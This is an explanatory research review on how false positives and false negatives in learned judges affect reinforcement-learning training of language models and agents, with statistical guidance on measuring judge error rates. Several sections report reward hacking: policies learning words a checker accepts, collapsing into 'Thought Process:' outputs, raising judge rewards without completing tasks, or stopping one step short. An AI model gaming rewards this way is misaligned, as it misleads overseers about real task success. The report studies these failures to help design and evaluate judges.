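Training can improve a policy even when most of the rewards go to failed attempts. If a judge's errors are random and it accepts a higher rate of successes than of failures, the policy still learns in the right direction, and the errors mainly slow it down. This is the best argument for worrying less about error rates, but it doesn't apply when a judge keeps accepting one kind of failure that the policy can learn to produce.

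### Random errors and the advantage gap

*Rate or Fate?*, published in January 2026, works out what GRPO does with a judge that makes random errors. Let b be the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The judge accepts a share TPR of the successes and a share FPR of the failures, so the share of all attempts it accepts is:

q = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is q and the standard deviation is σ = √(q × (1 − q)). The average advantage is therefore (TPR − q) / σ for a success and (FPR − q) / σ for a failure. Subtracting one from the other removes q:

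advantage gap = (TPR − FPR) / σ = J / σ

Since σ is positive, the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, training makes successes more likely relative to failures. If J is 0, training favors neither, and if J is negative, it favors failures.

This holds even when precision is poor. When 5% of attempts succeed, the earlier example judge (TPR 0.9, FPR 0.1) gives two thirds of its rewards to failures. Each accepted attempt gets an advantage of about +2.48, and each rejected one gets −0.40. But the judge rejects 90% of the failures, and their combined penalties outweigh the rewards for the other 10%. On average, a success gets +2.19 and a failure gets −0.12. This gap of 2.3 is half the gap a perfect judge would produce.

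In the simplest version of the theory, the success rate grows at a speed proportional to (J / σ) × [b × (1 − b)]². It eventually approaches 100% if J is positive, so errors slow learning but don't lower the final success rate. The paper estimates that training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with perfect rewards. If both error rates are 25%, the formula gives exactly twice as many steps when half the attempts succeed. When only a tenth succeed, it gives about three times as many, because the errors also increase σ.

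The result depends on several assumptions:

- The chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the attempt succeeded, so the judge is equally likely to accept every kind of failure.
- Groups are very large and each update is small, so chance differences between groups average out.
- The policy already succeeds sometimes, because training can't reinforce a success that never occurs.
- Training has no *KL penalty*, a common addition that discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. With a KL penalty, the policy settles at a success rate that depends on J, so a worse judge leaves it permanently worse.

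Training also has to stop at some point. With a fixed budget, a policy that learns more slowly ends up less capable.

### Why false positives can still cost more

Two judges with the same J can teach at different speeds, because their errors affect σ differently. Here are two judges with a J of 0.3:

| FPR | False negative rate | J/σ when 10% of attempts succeed | J/σ when 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
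| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

When 90% of attempts fail, the first judge accepts 53% of all attempts and the second accepts 23%. GRPO divides each judge's signal by the standard deviation of its rewards, which is largest when the judge accepts half of the attempts. The second judge's signal is therefore about 19% stronger. In groups of eight the difference is smaller, with a signal of 0.56 for the first judge and 0.62 for the second. When 90% of attempts succeed, these results are reversed and the first judge's signal is stronger.

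This asymmetry comes entirely from dividing by σ. In Dr. GRPO, the variant that skips this division, the gap is J, and both kinds of error reduce it equally at any success rate.

*Rate or Fate?* tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly flipping the verdicts of the unit tests. These are the success rates on 594 other problems after two passes through the training data, averaged over five runs:

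| J | FPR | False negative rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The order of the results matches the theory. At a J of 0.3, the model gained 3.2 points when all the errors were false negatives and 1.8 points when they were all false positives, as the formula predicts for a model that fails most problems. None of the runs with errors reached the score of the run without errors. The experiment supports the predicted direction of learning, but doesn't show that a policy trained on faulty rewards eventually catches up.

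The paper also derives how quickly the remaining failures disappear once the policy usually succeeds. After t steps, the failure rate is proportional to 1/t² if the judge has no false negatives, and to 1/t if it has some. The paper presents its 16.0% against 14.6% result as support for these rates, but they imply that the judge with no false negatives should do better, and it did worse. The result instead fits the formula for the early part of training, when most attempts fail.

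### How much random error can training absorb?

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that training can tolerate a lot of one kind of random error. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems, with a group of 16 attempts per problem, and reversed the test results for some entire groups. With perfect rewards, the model's programs passed 89% of the tests on 90 validation problems. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the pass rate by less than one point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. These estimates are uncertain, and at 20% the true loss could be as large as 2.9 points. At 40%, performance dropped sharply.

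Reversing every result in a group is a mild error because it flips the sign of each advantage without changing its size. If this happens to 30% of groups, the correct 70% outweigh them, and on average 40% of the original signal remains. Errors on individual attempts distort the comparison between attempts in the same group. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing 10% of individual results lowered the model's best score by 3.6 points, more than reversing 30% of whole groups did. Most comparisons between types of error rest on one or two runs per setting.

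They also tried 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, but these can't show which error does more harm. Their method turned every failed test in a group into a pass, or every pass into a failure. Either change gives all the attempts in the group the same reward, so the model can't learn from them which were correct. Swapping the two rates therefore makes no difference to what the model learns about correctness.

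Other models tolerate less error in their rewards. *Checking the Checkers*, the October 2026 review of 58 studies, reports that a Llama model collapsed when researchers flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, even though J was 0.4 and the theory therefore predicts only slower learning.

### Same error rates, opposite effects

Random errors are less harmful than systematic ones because the policy can't learn to cause them. If a judge accepts 10% of every kind of failure, the policy can't increase its reward by switching from one kind to another, only by succeeding more often.

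Now consider a second judge with the same TPR of 0.9 and FPR of 0.1. It accepts every failed run that stops one step before the end, and these make up a tenth of all failures. It rejects every other failure. If 5% of attempts succeed, the two judges produce these average advantages:

| Type of attempt | Judge with random errors | Judge that accepts runs stopping one step short |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +2.19 | +2.19 |
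| Failure that stops one step short | −0.12 | +2.48 |
| Any other failure | −0.12 | −0.40 |

Under the second judge, a policy that always stopped one step short would earn a reward every time, while a policy that always succeeded would earn one 90% of the time. Both judges start with a J of 0.8, but the theory applies only to the first, because it assumes that the judge accepts every kind of failure equally often.

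More generally, the average advantage of any kind of attempt is its acceptance rate minus q, divided by σ. Training at first reinforces any kind of failure that the judge accepts more often than the average attempt. This reinforcement may be temporary if the judge accepts real successes even more often, because q rises as successes become more common.

*Checking the Checkers* uses a similar distinction to explain why studies of faulty rewards seem to disagree. *Random* errors depend only on whether the attempt succeeded, while *systematic* errors also depend on some feature of the task or the attempt. A systematic false positive is *exploitable* if the policy can produce that feature often enough for training to reinforce it. The review concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, exploitable false positives can stop or reverse it, and systematic errors that the policy can't trigger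 have limited effects or gradually lower accuracy.

The clearest comparison comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, which trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers. The researchers started with an exact checker and added errors to it. These are the final accuracies on 500 new questions:

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
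| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing a word linked to sound working | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing a word linked to a bad habit | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the judge accepted half of all wrong answers at random, Qwen scored 3.4 points lower. When it accepted responses containing one particular word, Qwen scored 85 points lower, because it learned the way of responding that went with that word, which was to write program code and make up the output. A second word went with ordinary step-by-step working, so when the judge accepted responses containing that word, Qwen kept most of its ability but stopped improving.

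Randomly rejecting half of the correct answers hurt OLMo more than randomly accepting half of the wrong ones. This fits the J/σ formula for a model that spends much of its training above 50% accuracy. For Qwen, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

### What makes an error exploitable?

Whether an error is exploitable depends on the policy as well as the judge. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* repeated the experiment with 51 short phrases, one per training run. The outcome depended mainly on how often the model already used the phrase and whether the phrase was linked to better or worse answers. One phrase linked to worse answers appeared in 12.8% of the model's early responses, and accuracy collapsed to 2%. Another was just as strongly linked to worse answers but appeared in only 5.9% of early responses. The model gradually stopped using it and reached 89% accuracy, about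 the same as with a perfect checker. A separate model, already trained to follow instructions, never used the phrase that had caused the collapse, so that error did not harm its training.

How often false positives occur also matters. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing the most damaging word only half the time, the models didn't learn to exploit it, and training worked nearly as well as with a perfect checker. A correct answer earned a reward every time, so it was always the better choice.

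But a lower overall FPR doesn't guarantee a better result. The checker that accepted answers close to the correct one originally allowed them to be either too high or too low. The researchers then allowed only one of these directions, which lowered the checker's initial FPR. The trained models did worse, especially OLMo, probably because the new checker pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

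A judge that accepts an agent's nearly finished task makes an error similar to this checker's. An agent trained with such a judge might become good at nearly finishing tasks and then stop improving, because completing the last step earns little extra reward. No experiment described here tests this directly.

Using a perfect checker on some training steps can help. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* found that models that had stopped improving mostly recovered when one step in ten used the perfect checker. Preventing a collapse required it on every second step.

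### When weak tests did no measurable harm

The best evidence that systematic false positives can be harmless comes from a July 2026 experiment on code. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python tasks, using one of two sets of tests as the reward. The original set has about three tests per task and accepts some wrong programs. The stricter set has about 105 tests per task. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis before collecting the data, and trained the model five times with each set, for 400 steps per run.

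The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the stricter tests did. Zhang scored models trained on each set of tests on 292 held-out tasks, using the stricter tests for both. The models trained on the stricter tests were ahead by only 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. The extra reward didn't reflect better programming, but training on the original tests didn't make the models measurably worse.

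These errors were systematic, because the weak tests accepted the same wrong program every time. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task to find the tasks with weak tests. On those tasks, 46% of the programs accepted during training failed the stricter tests, compared with 2% on the other tasks. Some of these programs failed only because of mistakes in the stricter tests, but a detailed audit found that about half were wrong.

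The model didn't learn to produce more false positives. Their share of the accepted programs stayed flat over 400 steps, and it didn't grow in 800-step follow-up runs with two other models. Untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. On the task with the most persistent problem, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. A likely explanation is that each task's tests had their own gaps, so a mistake that passed on one task didn't help on the next.

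A learned judge makes the same kinds of error on every task. If it accepts runs that stop one step before the task is done, an agent can earn rewards for stopping early when booking a table, changing a setting or buying cereal. Zhang's result therefore doesn't show that training survives a judge whose errors the agent can learn to trigger. It also covers only small models, short programs and a few hundred training steps.

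Plesner and colleagues' results with learned judges look less reassuring. They replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87.1%, close to the 90.0% it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% early in training and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. The policy may have learned to exploit the smaller judge, but the researchers did only one training run per judge and didn't identify what the policy had learned.

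### What a test of a judge should report

Two judges with the same false positive rate can have opposite effects on training, so researchers should report what the false positives have in common. They could group failed runs by type, such as runs that skip the last step or change the wrong setting, and report how often the policy produces each type and how often the judge accepts it. The most dangerous types are those the judge accepts more often than real successes, because a policy can get more reward by failing that way than by succeeding.

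Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code. Of the 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers*, 46 trained a model, and 44 of those used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematical tasks. The review found no training studies of judges for agents, though Mao and colleagues' WebShop experiment comes close. OSReward and MobileJudgeBench sort judges' errors by type, which shows what many false positives have in common. But they classify only wrong verdicts, so they don't show how many similar failures the judges correctly rejected.

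## What can a small held-out set show?

Test sets for judges usually contain between a hundred and about a thousand trajectories, and each error rate is calculated from only some of them. A judge with a true false positive rate of 5% can therefore produce no false positives on a test set with few failed runs. The estimate is even less reliable when several runs come from the same task, or when developers used the test trajectories to improve the judge.

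### How much data is behind each rate

A *confidence interval* shows how far off an estimate could be because the test happened to include some runs and not others. If researchers repeated the test many times with new runs, 95% of their 95% intervals should contain the true rate. These are the intervals for the GLM-4.5V judge, calculated from its counts on *CUARewardBench*:

| Metric | Counts | Estimate | 95% interval |
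|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 218 of 272 | 80.1% | 75.0–84.5% |
| Recall | 107 of 139 | 77.0% | 69.3–83.2% |
| FPR | 22 of 133 | 16.5% | 11.2–23.8% |
| Precision | 107 of 129 | 82.9% | 75.5–88.5% |

The highest plausible value in the FPR's interval is twice the lowest. The judge's estimated J is 0.60, but the true value could be anywhere from about 0.51 to 0.70.

These intervals assume that the test runs are a random sample of the runs the judge will face. CUARewardBench kept only runs of fewer than 25 steps and left out tasks that eight or more of its ten agent configurations solved. A judge's error rate can depend heavily on run length. When Sun and colleagues compared eight judges with OSWorld's checkers, the combined FPR was 20% on shorter runs and 37% on runs of more than 16 steps. Adding more short runs to a test set would narrow the interval, but the estimate still wouldn't apply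 to long runs.

### Why the usual formula fails near zero

The most common 95% interval is the observed rate p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where n is the number of runs behind the rate:

standard error = √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n)

This formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples are roughly normally distributed (bell-shaped). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the formula for language-model evaluations, but most of its examples have thousands of questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on smaller simulated evaluations. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

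That figure is an average over true rates from 0 to 100%, and the formula does much worse near zero, where a good judge's FPR should be. If a judge accepts no failed runs, p̂ is 0 and the interval runs from 0 to 0. If the true FPR is 2% and the test has 59 failed runs, the judge will accept none of them in 30% of such tests, so the interval will miss the true rate at least 30% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

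The *Wilson interval*, used in the table above, fixes this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate p instead of from the observed rate. It includes every p for which:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The *exact binomial interval* (also called Clopper–Pearson) uses the probability of each possible number of false positives directly, without the normal approximation. For one false positive in 59 failed runs, the usual formula gives −1.6% to 5.0%, which includes impossible negative rates. The Wilson interval is 0.3% to 9.0%, and the exact interval is 0.04% to 9.1%.

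Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian alternative, because exact intervals are usually wider than necessary. But the exact method is better for showing that an FPR is below some limit, because its 95% intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

### What zero false positives can show

If a judge's true FPR is f, the probability that it accepts none of n independent failed runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest FPR that is still plausible is the one that makes this probability 5%:

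upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With no false positives in 30 failures, the true FPR could be as high as 9.5%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. The 3.6% given earlier for Mohammadi's judge, which flagged none of 100 clean runs, is the upper end of a two-sided interval. The one-sided bound for that result is 3.0%.

Showing that an FPR is very low takes many failed runs, and even one false positive raises the number considerably:

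| False positives found | Failures needed to show an FPR below 5% | Below 2% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 | 628 |

Showing that a judge's FPR is below 1% takes about 300 failed trajectories, and the judge must reject all of them. A test set with equal numbers of successes and failures would therefore need about 600 trajectories. OSReward has enough failures (579), but CUARewardBench has only 133, and a judge that rejected all 133 could still have an FPR as high as 2.2%.

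The Universal Verifier's reported FPR of 1% was measured on even fewer failures. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* doesn't say how many of the 140 runs failed, but it gives FPRs of 3.4%, 5.1% and 6.8% for other versions of the judge, which match 2, 3 and 4 false positives out of 59 failed runs. One false positive out of 59 would be 1.7%. The reported figure can be lower because it is the mean of three runs of the judge, and it fits a total of one or two false positives across all three.

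If the judge accepted none of the 59 failures, its true FPR could still be as high as 5%. If it accepted one, its true FPR could be as high as 7.8%. For a policy that succeeds 5% of the time, the judge's recall of 68% would give a precision of 78% at an FPR of 1%, but only 42% at an FPR of 5%.

The paper also gives a margin of ±0.01 for this FPR, which is the standard deviation across the three runs, not a confidence interval. All three runs used the same trajectories, so the margin measures how repeatable the result is, but not how much the FPR might change with a different set of failed trajectories.

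On the second dataset, the judge's FPR was 8%, or about 7 of 89 failures. An exact test comparing this with one false positive in 59 gives a p-value of 0.15, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 15% of the time if the true rates were equal. With no false positives in 59, the p-value is 0.04, so a single verdict determines whether the difference between the datasets is significant at the conventional 5% level.

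### Several attempts at one task

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but most test sets include several attempts at the same task. If a task asks for the nearest parking lot and the judge doesn't check which one is nearest, the judge may accept every agent's failed attempt, so four such failures give little more information than one.

Statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*. For m runs per task, it is:

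design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's errors on different attempts at the same task. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if, on each task, the judge is right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative. With four attempts per task and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so 200 attempts are as informative as about 80 independent ones. With eight attempts per task, as in a typical GRPO group, the equivalent number is about 44. For an FPR, m is the number of failed attempts per task.

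Grouping can greatly reduce the effective sample size of ordinary language-model tests. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions.

The loss may be smaller for agent judges. MobileJudgeBench has 931 trajectories from 289 tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* reports accuracy intervals for 30 judges that account for the grouping of trajectories by task. These are typically about 15% wider than intervals that treat every trajectory as independent. This suggests a design effect of about 1.3 and a ρ of roughly 0.15, so the 931 trajectories give about as much information as 700 independent ones. The correlation could be higher for false positives alone, which the paper doesn't report separately.

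The paper calculated its intervals with a *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples tasks instead of trajectories:

1. Draw tasks at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Include every attempt at each task, as many times as the task was drawn.
3. Recalculate the judge's error rate.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

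This method fails when a judge has no false positives, because every resampled set will also have none and the interval will be 0 to 0. The safest alternative is the exact bound, counting tasks instead of runs. If the judge accepted none of 30 failures from 10 tasks, the upper bound would be 26% instead of 9.5%. The higher figure assumes the worst case, in which attempts at the same task always get the same verdict.

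### Comparing two judges

When two judges evaluate the same trajectories, only the cases where exactly one is right help show which is more accurate. Suppose that on a set of 200 trajectories, the first judge alone is right on 10 and the second alone is right on 6. The first judge's accuracy is two percentage points higher. But if the judges were equally good, either would be equally likely to be right on each of the 16 disagreements, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6 would happen about 45% of the time (p ≈ 0.45). With 16 disagreements, the split would have to be at least 13 to 3 for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

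A paired comparison, which scores both judges on the same trajectories, is more sensitive than comparing two separate accuracy figures, because a hard set of trajectories lowers both judges' scores. In MobileJudgeBench, the simple judge built on GPT-5-mini had an accuracy of 90.8% (interval 88.5% to 92.8%), and a method called AndroidArena, using the same model, had an accuracy of 88.2% (interval 85.7% to 90.3%). The paired difference is 2.6 points (interval 0.5 to 4.6), so the simple judge was probably better, even though the intervals for the two accuracies overlap.

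The top two judges were much closer. The simple judge beat a method called SPA-Bench by 0.1 points with GPT-5-mini (interval −1.8 to +1.9) and by 1.1 points with Gemini 3 Flash (interval −0.8 to +2.8). *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* found that the best two methods were statistically tied on all five models it tested.

The top three models in OSReward's ranking are also too close to rank reliably. Claude Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.2 points, or about two trajectories out of 1,019, but Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest balanced accuracy of the three.

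Detecting a small difference in accuracy between two judges takes more data than most test sets have. Suppose the judges disagree on a tenth of trajectories, and one is truly two percentage points more accurate. A test would need about 1,900 independent trajectories to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% level, or about 850 if the difference were three points. Comparing false positive rates would take that many failed runs, because the rate is calculated only from failed runs.

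Comparing many judges at once also makes some differences appear by chance. The 27 judges in OSReward form 351 pairs, so even if all the judges were equally accurate, about 18 pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends both pairing the results and correcting for the number of comparisons.

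### When a judge changes its verdict

Sun and colleagues ran each judge five times at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that adds randomness to a model's output. Rerunning the judges changed 6–9% of verdicts but barely affected accuracy, because the changes from right to wrong roughly cancelled out those from wrong to right.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't always make verdicts repeatable. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* ran the simple judge three times on 100 trajectories. The verdict changed on 4 trajectories with Gemini 3 Flash at temperature 0, and on 6 with GPT-5-mini, whose temperature users can't change. Accuracy varied more than in OSReward because the sample was smaller. Its standard deviation across the three runs was 1.0 points for Gemini and 2.1 for GPT-5-mini.

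This instability can distort comparisons. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for paired and clustered statistics, notes that one model's score can vary between runs by more than the published gap between two models. One way to check for this is to compare a judge with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any apparent difference must be noise.

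Running a judge several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but doesn't replace a larger test set. Suppose a judge is 90% accurate and two runs of it disagree on 8% of trajectories. About 44% of the variance in its measured accuracy then comes from its own randomness, by Miller's method of separating the two sources of error. Averaging many runs would remove that part and make the interval about a quarter narrower, but the rest of the variance comes from which trajectories are in the set. Three runs on the same 59 failures therefore provide less information than one run on 177 different failures.

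Repeated runs also help to separate random false positives from systematic ones. A single run can't distinguish a judge that accepts the same 10% of failures every time from one that accepts each failure 10% of the time.

### Tuning a judge on the test set

If developers try many prompts or thresholds and report the best result on the same trajectories, that result will look better than it should. Suppose they try 20 prompts, each with a true FPR of 10%, on a test set with 60 failures. If the prompts make unrelated errors, the best one will accept about two of the 60 failures on average, for an apparent FPR of 3.5%. Real prompts tend to make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

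The Universal Verifier's designer tuned it over 32 experiments on the same runs used to test it, and the AI agent that later revised it chose between versions by their scores on those runs. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* also describes a trial in which the agent started from blank prompts and a second agent checked that it wasn't copying test examples into them. This check guards against memorization, but not against choosing a version that scored best by chance.

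Some of the revising agent's choices depended on very little evidence. The system undid one change because the new version had two false positives. The agent kept its sixth version, but when it reran the judge without changing anything, kappa was 0.64. It concluded that the earlier score had been lucky. It then reapplied a change it had rejected for lowering kappa, and kept it this time. With identical prompts, kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71.

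The ensemble in *CUARewardBench* has a similar problem. Its designers chose the models and prompts after seeing how each performed on the 272 trajectories, then scored the ensemble on the same set. The ensemble's precision was 89.8%, with an interval of 82% to 94% that doesn't account for this reuse of the data.

The best protection is to tune the judge on one group of tasks and test it once on another. AgentRewardBench's 196 development trajectories allow this separation. The split should be by task, because otherwise attempts at the same task will end up in both groups.

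If the set is too small to split once, researchers can leave out one part at a time, as the MobileJudgeBench study did with its six source benchmarks. For each of its five models, the study chose a judging method using five of the benchmarks and tested it on the sixth. The chosen method was among the top two on the left-out benchmark in 23 of 30 cases.

Even a separate test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Once its results are public, other researchers can see which runs earlier judges got wrong and design new judges to get those runs right.

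### Small subgroups and familiar tasks

Dividing a test set by application or type of failure can reveal a judge's weaknesses, but it leaves few runs in each group. CUARewardBench covers ten categories of software, and two, the Thunderbird email program and the VLC media player, have only 8 failed runs each. A judge that rejected all 8 could still have a true FPR of 31% in that category.

Perfect scores in small groups can be especially misleading. *CUARewardBench* reports 100% precision for a judge called SE-WSM-7B on tasks that involve several applications. The other published figures imply that it accepted only 2 of those 36 runs. Both had succeeded, but its true precision could be as low as 22%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B also had 100% precision on these tasks with one of the prompts, but it accepted 14 runs, so its true precision is probably at least 81%.

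Small groups can also produce patterns that don't hold up. The GPT-5-mini judge's high FPR on an agent built on the same model was measured on only 56 failures. After adjusting for the leniency of judges built on other models, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* found an excess of 11 points, with an interval of 0.8 to 21 points. Across all six judging methods, the difference was only 2.1 points, with an interval of −3.4 to +7.8. The evidence that GPT-5-mini favours its own agent is therefore weak.

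A judge may also do better on tasks it saw during training. SE-WSM-7B learned from 860 attempts at 43 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, and CUARewardBench also takes tasks from OSWorld, so the two sets probably share some tasks. The judge's precision was 89% on Chrome tasks and 65% on the rest, which is what we would expect if it did better on familiar tasks. But it accepted only 9 Chrome runs, too few to show that the overlap caused the difference.

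Sun and colleagues checked for this problem before testing their own judges. They compared every training instruction with every OSReward instruction, using a model that scores similarity in meaning, and no pair scored above their threshold. This makes copied tasks unlikely, but it can't rule out differently worded tasks that test the same skill. Outside researchers also can't run this check on commercial judges whose training data is private.

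### Correcting an agent's success rate

Uncertainty about a judge's error rates makes any success rate calculated from its verdicts uncertain too. Suppose the GLM-4.5V judge accepts 30% of a new agent's attempts. The correction described earlier gives a success rate of (0.30 − 0.165) / 0.604, or about 22%. But the FPR and recall come from only 272 labelled trajectories, so the true success rate could be from about 14% to 31%. Narrowing this range would require more labelled trajectories, however many attempts the judge evaluates.

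Published margins of error often understate the uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small. An evaluation whose standard error is half the correct size would need four times as much data to justify its published margin. The same paper cites work by Feng and colleagues (2026) on how to calibrate an imperfect judge before using it to certify that a system's failure rate is below a set limit.

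## Why do error rates change once training starts?

Error rates measured on a held-out set can be misleading even if the set is large and correctly labelled, because it contains runs by agents that existed when researchers collected it. During training, each update changes the policy and makes the kinds of run that the judge accepts more likely. *LiteGUI* (2026) trained a small screen-operating agent with a judge that scored the agent's plans. The judge agreed with people on 90% of a held-out set, but the paper cautions that this doesn't rule out *reward hacking*, in which a policy learns to earn reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

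A judge's error rates can shift during training even if the judge stays the same. The policy may succeed more often, its failures may become less obvious, and training may reinforce the failures that the judge marks as successes.

### The policy succeeds more often

As the base-rate example showed, a rising success rate is enough to improve precision. Precision drops again if developers move the policy to harder tasks.

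Success rates vary widely in practice. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* reports rates from 14% for the weakest combination of agent and source benchmark to 89% for the strongest. Over that range, the precision of the earlier example judge (TPR 0.9, FPR 0.1) would rise from 59% to 99%.

### Better agents make less obvious mistakes

The clearest evidence that stronger models' failures are harder to catch comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics solutions, its FPR, the share of wrong solutions it accepted, was 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for the stronger Qwen3-32B.

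The weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make other mistakes that were easy to spot. The stronger ones more often made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had gotten wrong at least once.

None of these models learned from the judge's verdicts, so the experiment measures the effect of solver strength without selection for the judge's mistakes. But the two solvers are different models rather than an early and a late version of one policy. The judge also belongs to the same family as the stronger solver, which may have made it more lenient toward that solver, although nearly all the judges showed the same pattern.

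Recall can change too. Zhou and colleagues found that judges were less likely to accept correct solutions when the problems were hard, often because the judges worked out their own answer and got it wrong. As a policy starts solving harder tasks, a larger share of its correct solutions could therefore go unrewarded.

There is less evidence from agents. *MobileGym* (2026) compared a phone agent before and after training. The judge was wrong about 5 of the original agent's 59 runs (8.5%) and 7 of the trained agent's 59 runs (11.9%). The paper suggests that the trained agent's runs were more complex and contained more confident statements that the judge could mistake for evidence of success. But 5 and 7 errors are far too few to establish a difference. A second judge also made 12 errors in total, with a different split between the two agents.

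### Training favours what the judge accepts

A policy can also raise the judge's FPR by producing more of the failures that the judge already accepts. The judge described earlier accepts failed runs that stop one step short and rejects all other failures. If runs that stop one step short grow from a tenth of all failures to half, its FPR rises from 10% to 50%.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes a comparison by Luo and colleagues that helps separate this effect from greater ability. Training with a learned reward model raised task success by 10.2 percentage points but also raised failures involving the wrong object by 10.9 points. Training with a simulator's own success signal raised success too, but wrong-object failures rose by only 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant. If greater ability alone caused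 these failures, they should have increased in both cases.

In the worst case, the policy learns to raise the judge's rewards without learning to do the task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained an agent on a robot assembly task, using a vision-language model as the judge. The judge's rewards rose during training, but the agent never completed the task.

A held-out set may contain no examples of the failure that training later favours. *Checking the Checkers* describes a language-model judge that tended to accept answers that opened with a phrase that only announced reasoning. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe to train with.

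*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how a judge's error rate changed as models were trained to answer medical and science questions. The judge decided which criteria each answer met. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit and calculated the share that a panel of stronger models unanimously rejected. With a weak judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

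That share is the false discovery rate among new acceptances, so it could rise even if the judge's false positive rate stayed the same. Once a policy has made most of the real improvements it can, false positives make up a larger share of what the judge newly accepts.

Selection doesn't always increase errors. In Zhang's experiment with weak code tests, the share of false positives stayed flat in two model families and fell in a third. Checking 16 programs per task before training also predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80).

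*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) supports the earlier explanation that each task's tests had different gaps. In its simplified model of training, a wrong answer spreads if enough tasks accept it, because each task that rejects it pushes the policy away from it. The judge's overall FPR doesn't affect whether the answer spreads. The threshold for spreading rises during training, so a wrong answer can become more common early on and rarer later.

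### Tracking a judge while an agent trains

The most direct evidence for computer-use agents comes from Wan and colleagues' comparison of reward models with OSWorld's checkers during training. These are the changes over 75 training steps, averaged over three applications:

| Reward model | Rise in share accepted by the judge | Rise in share accepted by the checker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
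| SeekJudge (their own) | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 4.2 points |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.0 points |
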